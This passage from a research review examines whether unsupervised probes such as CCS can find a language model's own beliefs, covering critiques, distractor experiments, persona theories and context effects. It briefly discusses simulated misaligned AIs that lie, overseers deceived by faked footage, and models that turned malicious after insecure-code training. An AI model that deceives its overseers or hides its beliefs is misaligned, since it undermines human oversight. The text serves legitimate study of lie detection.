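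One objection is that people are often confident and wrong, particularly when someone has deceived them. In the SmartVault, a person who saw the faked footage would be sure that the diamond was safe, so the human-opinion feature would be just as decisive as the model's belief. Burns replies that researchers can choose questions on which people have no opinion. That seems right, but the test then separates the model's belief only from the opinions of people who recognise their own ignorance, and the opinions of a character who is certain about everything would also pass.

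Burns proposes a different test for a model that also represents what a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, would say. Such an AI might be as well informed and as confident as the model, so confidence wouldn't distinguish the feature for its claims from the feature for the model's own beliefs. Researchers who have found both features but don't know which is which can still list the statements on which the two features disagree, and those are exactly the statements on which the simulated AI lies. Burns reasons that lying has to be deliberate, so the simulation should involve some internal record of when the AI is lying, while the model's own beliefs require no such record. Researchers would train one classifier to predict the disagreements from the activations behind one feature, and a second classifier to predict them from the activations behind the other. The feature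 whose activations predict the disagreements better would be the one that represents the misaligned AI's claims.

He offers this as a rough sketch. Both features are in the same network, often in the same layer, so researchers would still need a way to decide which activations belong to the simulation. The test also works only if the simulated speaker knows it is lying. Aristotle doesn't lie about the Sun, so a model playing him would have no lies to track, and the test would give no reason to prefer the assistant's astronomy to his.

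### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, agreed with much of this but thought that Burns had put too much emphasis on avoiding labels. For Christiano, the main question was how simply a model represents truth. He thought that methods without labels mostly work when this representation is simple, in which case ordinary labelled training should work as well. If a probe can read truth from a weighted sum of activations, then answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the strategies for seeming honest in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and training that favours simple probes will select honest answering. He saw label-free methods mainly as a check, since a probe that fails without labels has probably overfitted to them.

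He was also less impressed by the 2022 results. A model that is about to answer a question probably has a clean internal feature close to that answer, so it is unsurprising that CCS matches zero-shot prompting, and the evidence is how far CCS exceeds it. He saw no clear reason for a model to have such a simple representation of truth for sentences about things that people don't know. A reporter trained on human answers could either read out the truth or use the model's knowledge to work out whatever answer minimises its loss. Christiano asked which of these is simpler, and thought the odds better than even that it is reading out the truth, at least for models somewhat beyond human level.

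Burns put his confidence at about 75–80%, mostly because he expected that if a model didn't represent truth simply by default, developers could prompt or train it to. He didn't accept that label-free methods depend only on simplicity. His aim is to combine enough properties, such as negation, confidence and other logical rules, that only the model's belief satisfies them all. This differs from Christiano's position because it could work even where truth isn't the simplest feature. But if the network already has a direction for human opinion, neither simplicity nor consistency rules it out.

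### How a truth direction can arise in training

Whether models represent truth in a simple way depends partly on what training rewards. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way that ordinary text prediction could produce a truth direction. It starts from the same idea as Burns, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

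To check this, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were marked false. If the false events had been scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The observed rate was 0.09%, about twice as high. This evidence is indirect because labels of this kind normally mark an event as false when the article presents it as not having happened, even if the article is accurate, as when it correctly reports that a strike did not take place.

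The main experiment used an artificial language, to rule out the possibility that a model recognises falsehood by its style. Each training example has four parts, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability *ρ*, both answers are correct. Otherwise both are random. No word or turn of phrase distinguishes the two kinds of example, so the model can tell them apart only by checking the first answer against what it has memorised. When there are many possible answers, knowing which kind of example it is reading reduces the model's average loss on the second answer by

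*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small model, with a single attention layer (attention combines information from earlier tokens), on such examples with *ρ* = 0.99. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches and at first predicted the correct second answer even after a false first one. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised answer after a false first answer. This separation took longer to appear when false examples were rarer, but still appeared when they made up only one in a thousand.

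An invented example, in which each activation has two entries, illustrates how the model checks an answer. The attention layer adds up what it has stored about the subject and about the answer. If they match, their contributions cancel, and if they don't, something is left over. Suppose a match gives (1, 0), while mismatches give (1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on the facts. No weighted sum separates the match from both mismatches, because the match lies exactly halfway between them. The model then applies layer normalisation, which rescales every list of activations to a standard length. Rescaled to length 1, the match is still (1, 0), but the mismatches become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and a threshold of 0.85 on the first entry separates them from the match. The rescaling also makes the model more confident after a true statement, because the remaining entries become larger relative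 to the whole.

Real models share some of this behaviour. Llama 3 8B gave the correct completion of a factual sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to the activations at layer 11 tended to raise this probability again. Pythia-6.9B completed 24% of the test facts correctly after 3,000 training steps and 87.5% by the end of training. Over the same period, the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding context was true rose from 0.59 to 0.83. But the two phases overlapped more than in the small model, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that layer normalisation produced the direction in Pythia, where it emerged gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one possibility among several.

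Their account, which does not rely on style, supports Burns's premise that predicting text can lead a model to represent truth as a direction. It gives less support to the claim that the direction represents the model's own belief. In the artificial language, the "true" answer is the one that most often follows a given subject in training. If the training text usually said that people use only a tenth of their brains, a model that learned this way would treat that as true. The direction is also useful to the model because it indicates whether the current text is reliable, which is information about the speaker as well as the world.

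## The view that probes find whatever is most prominent

In December 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that logical consistency rules out almost none of the features a model represents, whereas Burns had expected it to rule out all but a few truth-like ones. They had hoped to build a deception detector by comparing what CCS found in a model's activations with the model's output. They abandoned that plan after concluding that CCS and similar methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the data. Their paper, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, supports this conclusion with two theorems and a series of experiments.

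### What the CCS loss allows

Take any rule *h* that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" copy of each question the score *p*₊ = *h* and the "No" copy the score *p*₋ = 1 − *h*. Then, for every question:

consistency = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0

confidence = min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

answer = ½[*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))] = *h*

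The loss is zero, its minimum, and the probe's answers reproduce *h*, which proves the first theorem. A probe that counts letters achieves the same loss as a perfect truth probe because the loss depends only on the two scores within each pair, not on what the question is about.

The second theorem shows that, for any probe and any yes-or-no classification of the questions, another probe produces that classification with exactly the same loss. The new probe replaces each score *s* with 1 − *s* wherever the original gives the unwanted answer. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, which turns a "Yes" into a "No" and leaves the pair as consistent as before. The proof requires a small correction to the confidence term, which originally rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. With the correction, both pairs have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

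Neither theorem shows that a linear probe can express an arbitrary classification, or that training would find it. A linear probe can't detect whether a new question has an even number of letters unless the model already represents something close to that. With thousands of weights, the probe could fit the pattern on a few hundred training questions, but the fit would fail on others. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge these limits of the theorems. They argue that the loss gives no reason to expect a truth probe, so the probe that training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. They add that nobody has shown why linear probes should find knowledge rather than many other things. This seems a fair answer to the argument from consistency, but truth might still be the easiest feature to find in practice.

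### Random words and Alice's opinions

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to ordinary datasets. Their main model was Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, which sorts the contrast pairs into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, which for CCS meant 50 different starting points.

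In the first experiment, the model read two copies of each IMDb film review, one followed by "positive" and the other by "negative". The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both copies for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. All three methods then dropped to 50% accuracy on the reviews' sentiment, which is chance. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes instead separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews, with 100% accuracy. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Mistral-7B, in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. CCS averaged 53%, while a probe trained on labels reached 94%. The sentiment of the reviews was therefore still easy to read from the activations, and the added words had only made it less prominent than another feature.

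Chinchilla's activations on DBpedia, a dataset in which the model chooses between two topics for a passage, provide a check on this explanation. The correct choice lay along the top principal component and the banana–shed distinction along the second. As the explanation predicts, PCA and k-means found the correct choice, but CCS sometimes found the correct choice and sometimes the banana–shed distinction.

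The second experiment replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copies, stated that she thought the review was positive or negative (chosen at random), and asked what the model thought. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and mostly failed to predict the sentiment of the review. For Chinchilla and T5-11B, a single statement of her opinion was enough to produce this result. The researchers varied the number of statements from zero to seven for T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and its probes predicted Alice's opinion only after several repetitions ("She says it's clearly positive", and so on). Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the instruction training made the model more robust.

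They also caution that these probes may not represent Alice's opinion. The prompt contains her "positive" or "negative", followed by the "positive" or "negative" that the contrast pair adds. A feature that only detects whether the two words match would produce the same results.

In the third experiment, Chinchilla had to infer Alice's answer about a new passage from a prompt showing her earlier answers. She had chosen the correct topic each time, except that she refused to answer "company" because she disliked capitalism. When the new passage was about a company, nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer even for companies. This complicates the view that such methods find whatever is most prominent, because many CCS probes gave Alice's answer even though the correct one was more prominent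 by PCA's measure.

The result is also hard to interpret as evidence about belief. The model read text ending with a sentence such as 'Alice says "Choice 1"'. If Alice always answers wrongly about companies, that sentence is true when Choice 1 is the wrong topic. A probe for the truth of the sentence would therefore match Alice's answers, and so would a probe for the word the model was about to output. The experiment shows that CCS can miss the correct topic, but it doesn't show whether CCS found a character's belief, the truth of the sentence, or the model's next word.

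When Laurito and colleagues repeated this experiment on Mistral-7B, none of their CCS probes followed Alice. The model's own answers often did, and its accuracy on company passages fell from 96% to 39%. This is some evidence for Burns's side, because probes trained without labels kept to the correct topic while the model's output moved towards Alice's answer. Laurito and colleagues think the result most likely differed because Mistral-7B is smaller than Chinchilla and Alice's bias was not a salient feature in it. The two models differ in other ways too, but if size is the reason, the problem could get worse as models improve.

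The last of these experiments added no distractor and used answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. Probes on Chinchilla's activations became more accurate when the prompt began with an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, whether or not the prompt attributed the instruction to a "Professor Smith". The effect was less systematic in the T5 models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge shouldn't depend on such an instruction, and that there is no principled way to decide which prompt reveals what the model knows.

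Laurito and colleagues found a similar effect in Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, another dataset of true and false claims. The instruction raised the accuracy of PCA from 66% to 79%, but a probe trained with labels scored 81% with or without it. The instruction seems to have made truth more prominent without making it easier to read from the activations.

### How a probe can detect bananas consistently

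The banana result puzzled Samuel Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*. Both copies of a review end with the same word, so a banana detector would score them both 1 or both 0. CCS should reject those scores because they are as inconsistent as possible. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, replied that the probe detects the exclusive-or (XOR) of "the text ends in 'Banana'" and "the label is 'negative'", which is 1 when exactly one of the two is true.

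| End of the text | Ends in "Banana" | Label is "negative" | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "negative. Banana" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "positive. Shed" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "negative. Shed" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A probe that detects the exclusive-or scores the two banana copies 1 and 0, and the two shed copies 0 and 1. Both pairs have zero loss. CCS then averages *p*₊ and 1 − *p*₋, which gives 1 for every banana pair and 0 for every shed pair. The final answers identify bananas, although the probe's direction does not represent bananas alone.

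No weighted sum of the first two columns produces the third, so a linear probe can find the exclusive-or only if the model represents it along its own direction. Subtracting the average of the "positive" copies and the average of the "negative" ones doesn't remove that direction. Half the copies in each group have an exclusive-or of 1 and half have 0, and subtracting the same average from both halves leaves the difference between them unchanged.

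Shah suggested that a model might do this because, if it represents two properties and their exclusive-or, later layers can compute any true-or-false function of the two with a weighted sum. The exclusive-or may be particularly useful when a statement comes with a "Yes" or "No", because whether the answer is right depends on both the statement and the word. Truth in a contrast pair is itself an exclusive-or. For a film review, it combines the review's sentiment with the attached label. A normalisation that removed every exclusive-or with the label would therefore remove the feature that CCS is supposed to find.

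Shah offered this explanation as speculation. Marks thought it very implausible that models represent the exclusive-or of arbitrary features and ran experiments to refute the idea, but reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) that Shah had been right. The number of combinations makes this hard to explain, because even ten features have 1,013 exclusive-ors of two or more. Marks considers the possibility that models may represent many of them by accident, as a result of other useful computations. The list of consistent features, which Burns described as short, could then be very long, even if most of them were too weakly represented for CCS to find.

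### How much the consistency rule contributes

If CCS works because beliefs obey the rule of negation, it should do much better than a method that ignores the rule. Farquhar and colleagues cite an observation by Scott Emmons (2023) that, in the original experiments by Burns and colleagues, PCA on the differences between the two copies was 97–98% as effective as CCS. Emmons concluded that much of CCS's performance came from the contrast pairs. In the DeepMind experiments, PCA and k-means also did about as well as CCS on Chinchilla with ordinary prompts, and varied less between seeds. CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would.

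A short calculation by Laurito and colleagues shows why. Let *X* and *Y* be the scores of the two copies along some direction, after subtracting the averages. PCA looks for the direction that maximises the variance of the difference:

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E[*X*²] + E[*Y*²] − 2E[*XY*]

Here E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which the confidence term in CCS rewards. The last term is large when the two scores have opposite signs, which the consistency term rewards. CCS and PCA therefore optimize for nearly the same thing, and both favor features that vary a lot.

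In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the two terms separately. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B with 30 random seeds, using five datasets where ordinary CCS worked well. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
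| Cities and countries | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDb reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The term that expresses the logic of belief had little effect by itself, and removing it usually did little harm. Schouten and Bloem explain that when activations hardly vary along a direction, every score is close to 0.5, so the two scores in a pair add up to about 1 whatever the direction represents. The confidence term prevents this by pulling the probe towards directions of high variance. On IMDb, probes trained with only the confidence term had an average cosine of more than 0.5 with the first principal component.

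Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to how much the activations vary. Their version performs about as well as CCS and doesn't depend on a random starting point.

Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, raised a different problem with the evidence for CCS. He found other probes that used completely different information from the CCS probe and were about as accurate on most datasets. On new pairs, a CCS probe sometimes had a higher loss than a probe that always gave the same score. He recommended comparing every result with those from probes with random weights.

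This baseline matters because Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide which end of a probe means "true". Under that rule, a probe that guessed at random on 100 questions would average about 54%, and a random direction can do better if truth accounts for much of the variation in the pairs. But Roger also concluded that CCS finds some feature that the datasets share, not just a separate quirk in each, though nobody had shown that this feature was the model's belief.

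### The beliefs of simulated agents

A better loss might exclude the banana feature, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that it would still not isolate the model's own belief, because a capable model also represents what other people and agents believe. Representing the views of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps it predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs can satisfy the same consistency rules as the model's own. Burns's list of candidates may also be long, because networks can store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular.

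Farquhar and colleagues extend the argument to future systems. Burns proposed distinguishing the model's beliefs from human opinion with questions that no person can answer, but a superintelligent system could also represent other superintelligent agents. It might represent an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong only about the question being tested. They point out that working out what would follow if one were wrong is an important part of reasoning, so the example is less contrived than it sounds.

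But a model that stores many sets of beliefs doesn't have to use them all at once, as Burns's Bill Gates example suggests. Farquhar and colleagues themselves think that some of these features may appear only under particular prompts. That would shorten the list for any one prompt, but a given prompt might also not elicit the model's own belief.

The researchers admit that they have no solid empirical evidence for a long list of truth-like features. They tried to get CCS to find the beliefs of other agents, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, but the resulting probes were inaccurate and inconsistent. The hypothesis may have been wrong, Chinchilla may have been too weak to notice the pattern, or the code may have had a bug. The researchers thought they had probably found no robust directions, and some probes had failed to generalise from the training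 statements to those used to interpret the probes. Most of the researchers still gave the hypothesis a probability of 90–95%, and one gave it 75%. They said these probabilities were lower than before the experiment, but they are still high for a hypothesis that had just failed its most direct test.

Five of the authors also estimated how useful such methods would be. They were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly in putting alignment strategies into practice. For the wider class of label-free methods based on consistency, their confidence was 70%. They named three findings that would change their minds considerably:

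- a demonstration, from the workings of the network, that an agent stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of agents it simulates
- a loss that needs no labels and whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect that it will find the agent's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether the agent's own knowledge is among the features that a method has found

They think the last of these is probably central to their disagreement with Burns and colleagues. They do not regard Burns and colleagues' results as evidence that the model's own belief is among the candidates.

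### Removing the distractors

Laurito and colleagues accept that salient distractors mislead CCS, but show that researchers can sometimes remove them without knowing what they are. Their method, Cluster-Norm, first averages the activations of the two copies in each pair. Because one copy is true and the other false, truth should largely cancel out, leaving what the copies share, such as the word "Banana". A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by these averages. Within each group, the method subtracts the average activations of the "positive" copies from those of each "positive" copy, and does the same for the "negative" ones.

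In the banana group, every "positive" copy has an exclusive-or of 1 and every "negative" copy has 0, so this subtraction removes the exclusive-or. It doesn't remove truth, because the group contains both positive and negative reviews. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B.

| Distractor | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster-Norm | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
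| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |

The improvement for random words is large and also appeared in most of the other models tested. Alice's stated opinion was a weaker distraction than in the DeepMind experiments. Even without Cluster-Norm, only a few CCS probes in Mistral-7B tracked her opinion, although most of the probes classified the reviews no better than chance.

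These distractors were uncorrelated with the correct answers. Suppose instead that Alice is right about 90% of the reviews. Then 90% of the reviews she calls "positive" really are positive, so subtracting that group's average also removes most of the variation due to truth. If we code truth as +1 or −1, its variance within the group is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, compared with 1 before the subtraction. For this reason, a persona that is usually right would be harder to remove than a random one.

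The method also needs the distractor to divide the dataset into groups. If every prompt asks for the same character's answers, there may be no such groups. Cluster-Norm made almost no difference in the Professor Smith experiment, and Laurito and colleagues say that it doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge the model simulates.

### Tests on newer models

Some later papers still interpret CCS scores as beliefs. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), for instance, describes CCS as a way to extract a model's latent factual beliefs. The most direct recent test suggests that this interpretation is still unsafe without checks against rival features. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics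 problems, one correct and one incorrect. They altered one solution in each pair at random. In one version a character agreed with it, in another it had extra punctuation, and in a third its verbs were in a different tense. The methods they tested lost accuracy when the added feature was highly salient, and the character's agreement was the most salient of the three.

They also used data in which the rival feature was already present. LIAR is a collection of political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. The prompt specified which property the model should judge. Most methods found political leaning whichever property the prompt specified, so they did well when it was leaning and badly when it was accuracy. Most methods likewise found toxicity in online comments even when the prompt specified another property. These results are more worrying than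 the banana experiment because nobody inserted anything into the text.

A probe trained with labels on simple number comparisons and then applied to the harder tasks also did worse on the difficult datasets, so labels from an easier task don't solve the problem. Training a probe on both the CCS loss and easy labelled examples helped in some cases, as did combining several probes, but neither was reliable. On LIAR, one combination of principal components avoided political leaning, but the same approach did not avoid the rival features in the online comments.

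*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary the researchers published in March 2026, describes another failure, this time in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. They mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, and a good method should have been uncertain about the latter. One method repeatedly prompted the model with its own earlier labels as examples, and ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. This method uses the model's output probabilities rather than its activations, so the result isn't evidence about a truth direction, but it does show that a search for labels that fit together can produce labels that match a political outlook.

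The criticism of CCS and PCA therefore still holds for Meta's 2024 Llama 3.1 models. More capable models might represent truth more prominently, or they might represent rival views more clearly, as Laurito and colleagues' explanation of their Alice result would suggest. Canavan and colleagues warn that on tasks where people can't supply the correct answers, they may not notice that a method has found the wrong feature until it fails badly.

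## The view that belief belongs to the persona and the context

Burns and his critics at DeepMind disagree about whether a search could find the model's own belief, but both sides describe that belief as separate from the beliefs of the characters a model simulates. Other researchers doubt that there is a separate belief to find. In their view, a language model represents what many possible speakers believe, and the helpful assistant is one of these speakers. "The model's own belief" would then be a loose term for the assistant's belief. A probe whose reading changed when the model played Aristotle might be working correctly, because it would be reading the simulated Aristotle's beliefs instead of the assistant's.

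### A model of many authors

One argument for this view starts from the training data. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, points out that the people who wrote this data contradict one another, so a model can't predict them all by settling on one view. It can predict each text better by inferring who is writing, because a writer's earlier claims help to predict the later ones. Andreas concludes that beliefs exist only for the individual agents a model represents in context, and that we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about anything.

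Andreas illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labels showing who wrote them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. Partway through an article, a linear probe could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for the first kind, 89% of its output fitted the beliefs of that kind of author.

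This network has no view of its own about the encyclopedia's world. The example shows that a network can predict well without beliefs of its own, but not that a model trained on the internet lacks them. Nothing in the encyclopedia's world favours one group of authors over another, whereas real authors who disagree about vaccines still agree about where Paris is.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion using the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think that the model likewise never commits to a single character.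 They conclude that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down" and that the underlying simulator has no beliefs.

The comparison works less well for facts. A model will keep naming Paris as the capital of France however often the user regenerates the reply. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a made-up answer will vary when regenerated, while a mistake made "in good faith" will stay much the same, because the model's weights contain the wrong information. Von Klinski and colleagues use a similar test for default belief, which requires the assistant to give a stable answer. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whom to credit with that answer. Shanahan and colleagues also limit their argument mainly to base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, and say that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after such training.

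### The assistant as one of the characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the argument to trained assistants. They propose that a model learns from its original training text to simulate many characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it makes sense to attribute beliefs to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, but are more doubtful about attributing them to the network.

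Some of Marks and colleagues' evidence comes from models that learned to write insecure code and then also expressed a wish to harm people. They explain that a malicious character would insert vulnerabilities, so the training made the Assistant more like such a character. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controlled this change also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same features for the Assistant as for other characters. But the evidence is about personality, and a model could use the same facts for many personalities.

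Marks and colleagues allow that the network could contain a fact that the Assistant gets wrong. Similarly, if a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may believe it too. Burns hopes to find such facts in the network, whether or not we call them its beliefs.

They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin toss decided between a task the Assistant likes and one it dislikes. In one version, it assigned 88% probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Before post-training, the model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had evidently affected text that the Assistant wasn't writing. If its beliefs also affect such text, a probe might detect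 them even while another character is speaking.

### Playing a role and realising it

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) ascribes quasi-beliefs to chatbots. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not it has a mind. By this definition, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has quasi-beliefs. A chatbot can have them even if the assistant is only a role, played as an actor might play Aristotle without believing that the Earth stands still. Chalmers ascribes a chatbot's quasi-beliefs to the thread of a conversation, a series of computations linked by memory of what came before, and not to the network or the hardware.

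This provides a way to distinguish playing a role from realising it. After the play, the actor books a flight on the assumption that the Earth turns, so his behaviour as a whole is that of someone pretending. In an ordinary assistant conversation, the model never drops the assistant role, so the thread has the assistant's quasi-beliefs. A model playing Aristotle could be doing either. If it drops the role when the user asks a serious question about satellites, it is best interpreted as an assistant pretending. If it reasons from a motionless Earth whatever the user asks, the thread has Aristotle's quasi-belief.

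In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that a single prompt to act as a villain can invert a model's quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions from context than psychological states. *Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) treats personas as fictional characters the model generates, partly because it is unclear how training would give a model a persona's mental states. A probe's score can't settle these disagreements, because they are about what to call the state the probe detects.

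### Truth as the mark of a truthful author

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers a testable version of this view. No source on the internet is right about everything, but reliable sources may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model could use these features to group them into a "truthful persona". A truth direction would then indicate that a reliable kind of author would write the text, not that the model had checked the claim itself.

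Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a model settles on a kind of author before it answers. They gave Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, questions from TruthfulQA and trained a linear probe to predict from the question alone whether the coming answer would be truthful. The probe reached an F1 score of about 65%, better than guessing. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives it finds.) Since the probe saw no answer, it can't have been detecting whether the answer was true. It may have detected a loaded style or a false assumption in the question, as they acknowledge.

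Next they fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful or untruthful answers and tested it on unrelated questions. As a control, they fine-tuned it on two ordinary question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers, as judged by another model or by people.

| Fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA (model judge) | TruthfulQA (human judges) | Other misconceptions (human judges) |
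|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| Truthful answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| Untruthful answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Alpaca can't have learned the answers to the test questions from the training questions, so the fine-tuning must have changed something more general. That could be the kind of author it imitates, or a habit specific to TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer. On the other misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score by only 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each score. The drop after untruthful fine-tuning was clearer.

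The remaining evidence comes from experiments by Joshi and colleagues with artificial arithmetic. They invented operations with two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and chose at random which meaning to call true. They then trained small networks on equations written by named agents. In one version, two agents nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each agent was truthful about different operations, so there was no generally truthful group. Probes trained to predict whether the network's next answer would be true worked better on new operations when there was a truthful group.

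In a further test, the network had to predict an agent's answers for an operation it had never seen that agent use. When the training data included a truthful group, the network predicted truthful answers for an agent that had been truthful on other operations. Without that group, it predicted wrong answers for even the most truthful agent, because the agent with the most similar record was wrong about that operation.

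These results show that grouping authors can produce something that looks like a truth direction. But because the "true" meanings were random, the network could learn only which agents went together, not that their meanings were true. Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial language had no named authors, so the network had to check each statement against what it had memorised. The two accounts predict different results for a claim that reliable sources usually get wrong but the model can work out. If the direction marks a reliable kind of author, it should classify the sources' answer as true.

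### Readings that change with the context

If belief belongs to the context, a statement's score along a truth direction should depend on what comes before it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tests this with school science questions. One question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The prompt states that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, and labels these premises "correct" or "incorrect". A probe then scores a proposed answer.

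Schouten and colleagues trained one probe on answers without premises and applied it at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. Right answers scored 0.78 on average after premises labelled correct, but 0.59 after the same premises were labelled incorrect. Wrong answers scored 0.24 and 0.41 respectively. The premises were true, so a model that relied only on its own knowledge of them would not have been affected by the labels.

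However, random characters and unrelated statements, when used as premises, moved this probe's scores about as much as relevant premises did. For a probe trained with premises present, the effect of such irrelevant text was still more than half as large. Another dataset used descriptions of pictures that the model couldn't see. After "Four children are playing in some water", the claim that the children are wet should become more likely only if the description is correct. Yet one probe gave claims of this kind an average score of 0.90 after correct descriptions and 0.81 after incorrect ones. It was probably responding more to the shared subject matter than to whether the description was accurate.

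In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found larger changes in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They first trained a probe on yes-or-no questions about basic facts, each paired with a "yes" or "no" answer. When a user declared that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included some reversed answers, the probe began to score false answers above true ones. The probe might therefore have been detecting which answer fit the conversation. To prevent this, they trained later probes on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions.

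They then replayed two conversations that Gemma hadn't produced. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. To measure the effect, they added up the difference between the probe's scores for the factual answer *a*⁺ and the non-factual answer *a*⁻ over all questions *q*:

margin = Σ [*s*(*q*, *a*⁺) − *s*(*q*, *a*⁻)]

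The margin stayed positive for general facts but turned negative for questions about the subject of the conversation. Gemma's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95% in each conversation, but on consciousness it fell from 86% to 36%, and on chakras from 78% to 0%. Accuracy on consciousness means agreement with labels that mark denials of subjective experience as factual. The probe's scores also reversed when Gemma itself took part in the consciousness conversation.

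In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect, even one about a conscious language model named Gemma. The scores changed somewhat less in the 12B version of Gemma, and little in the 4B version. Lampinen and colleagues, who include Shanahan, favor role-play as the explanation over a fundamental change in what the model believes.

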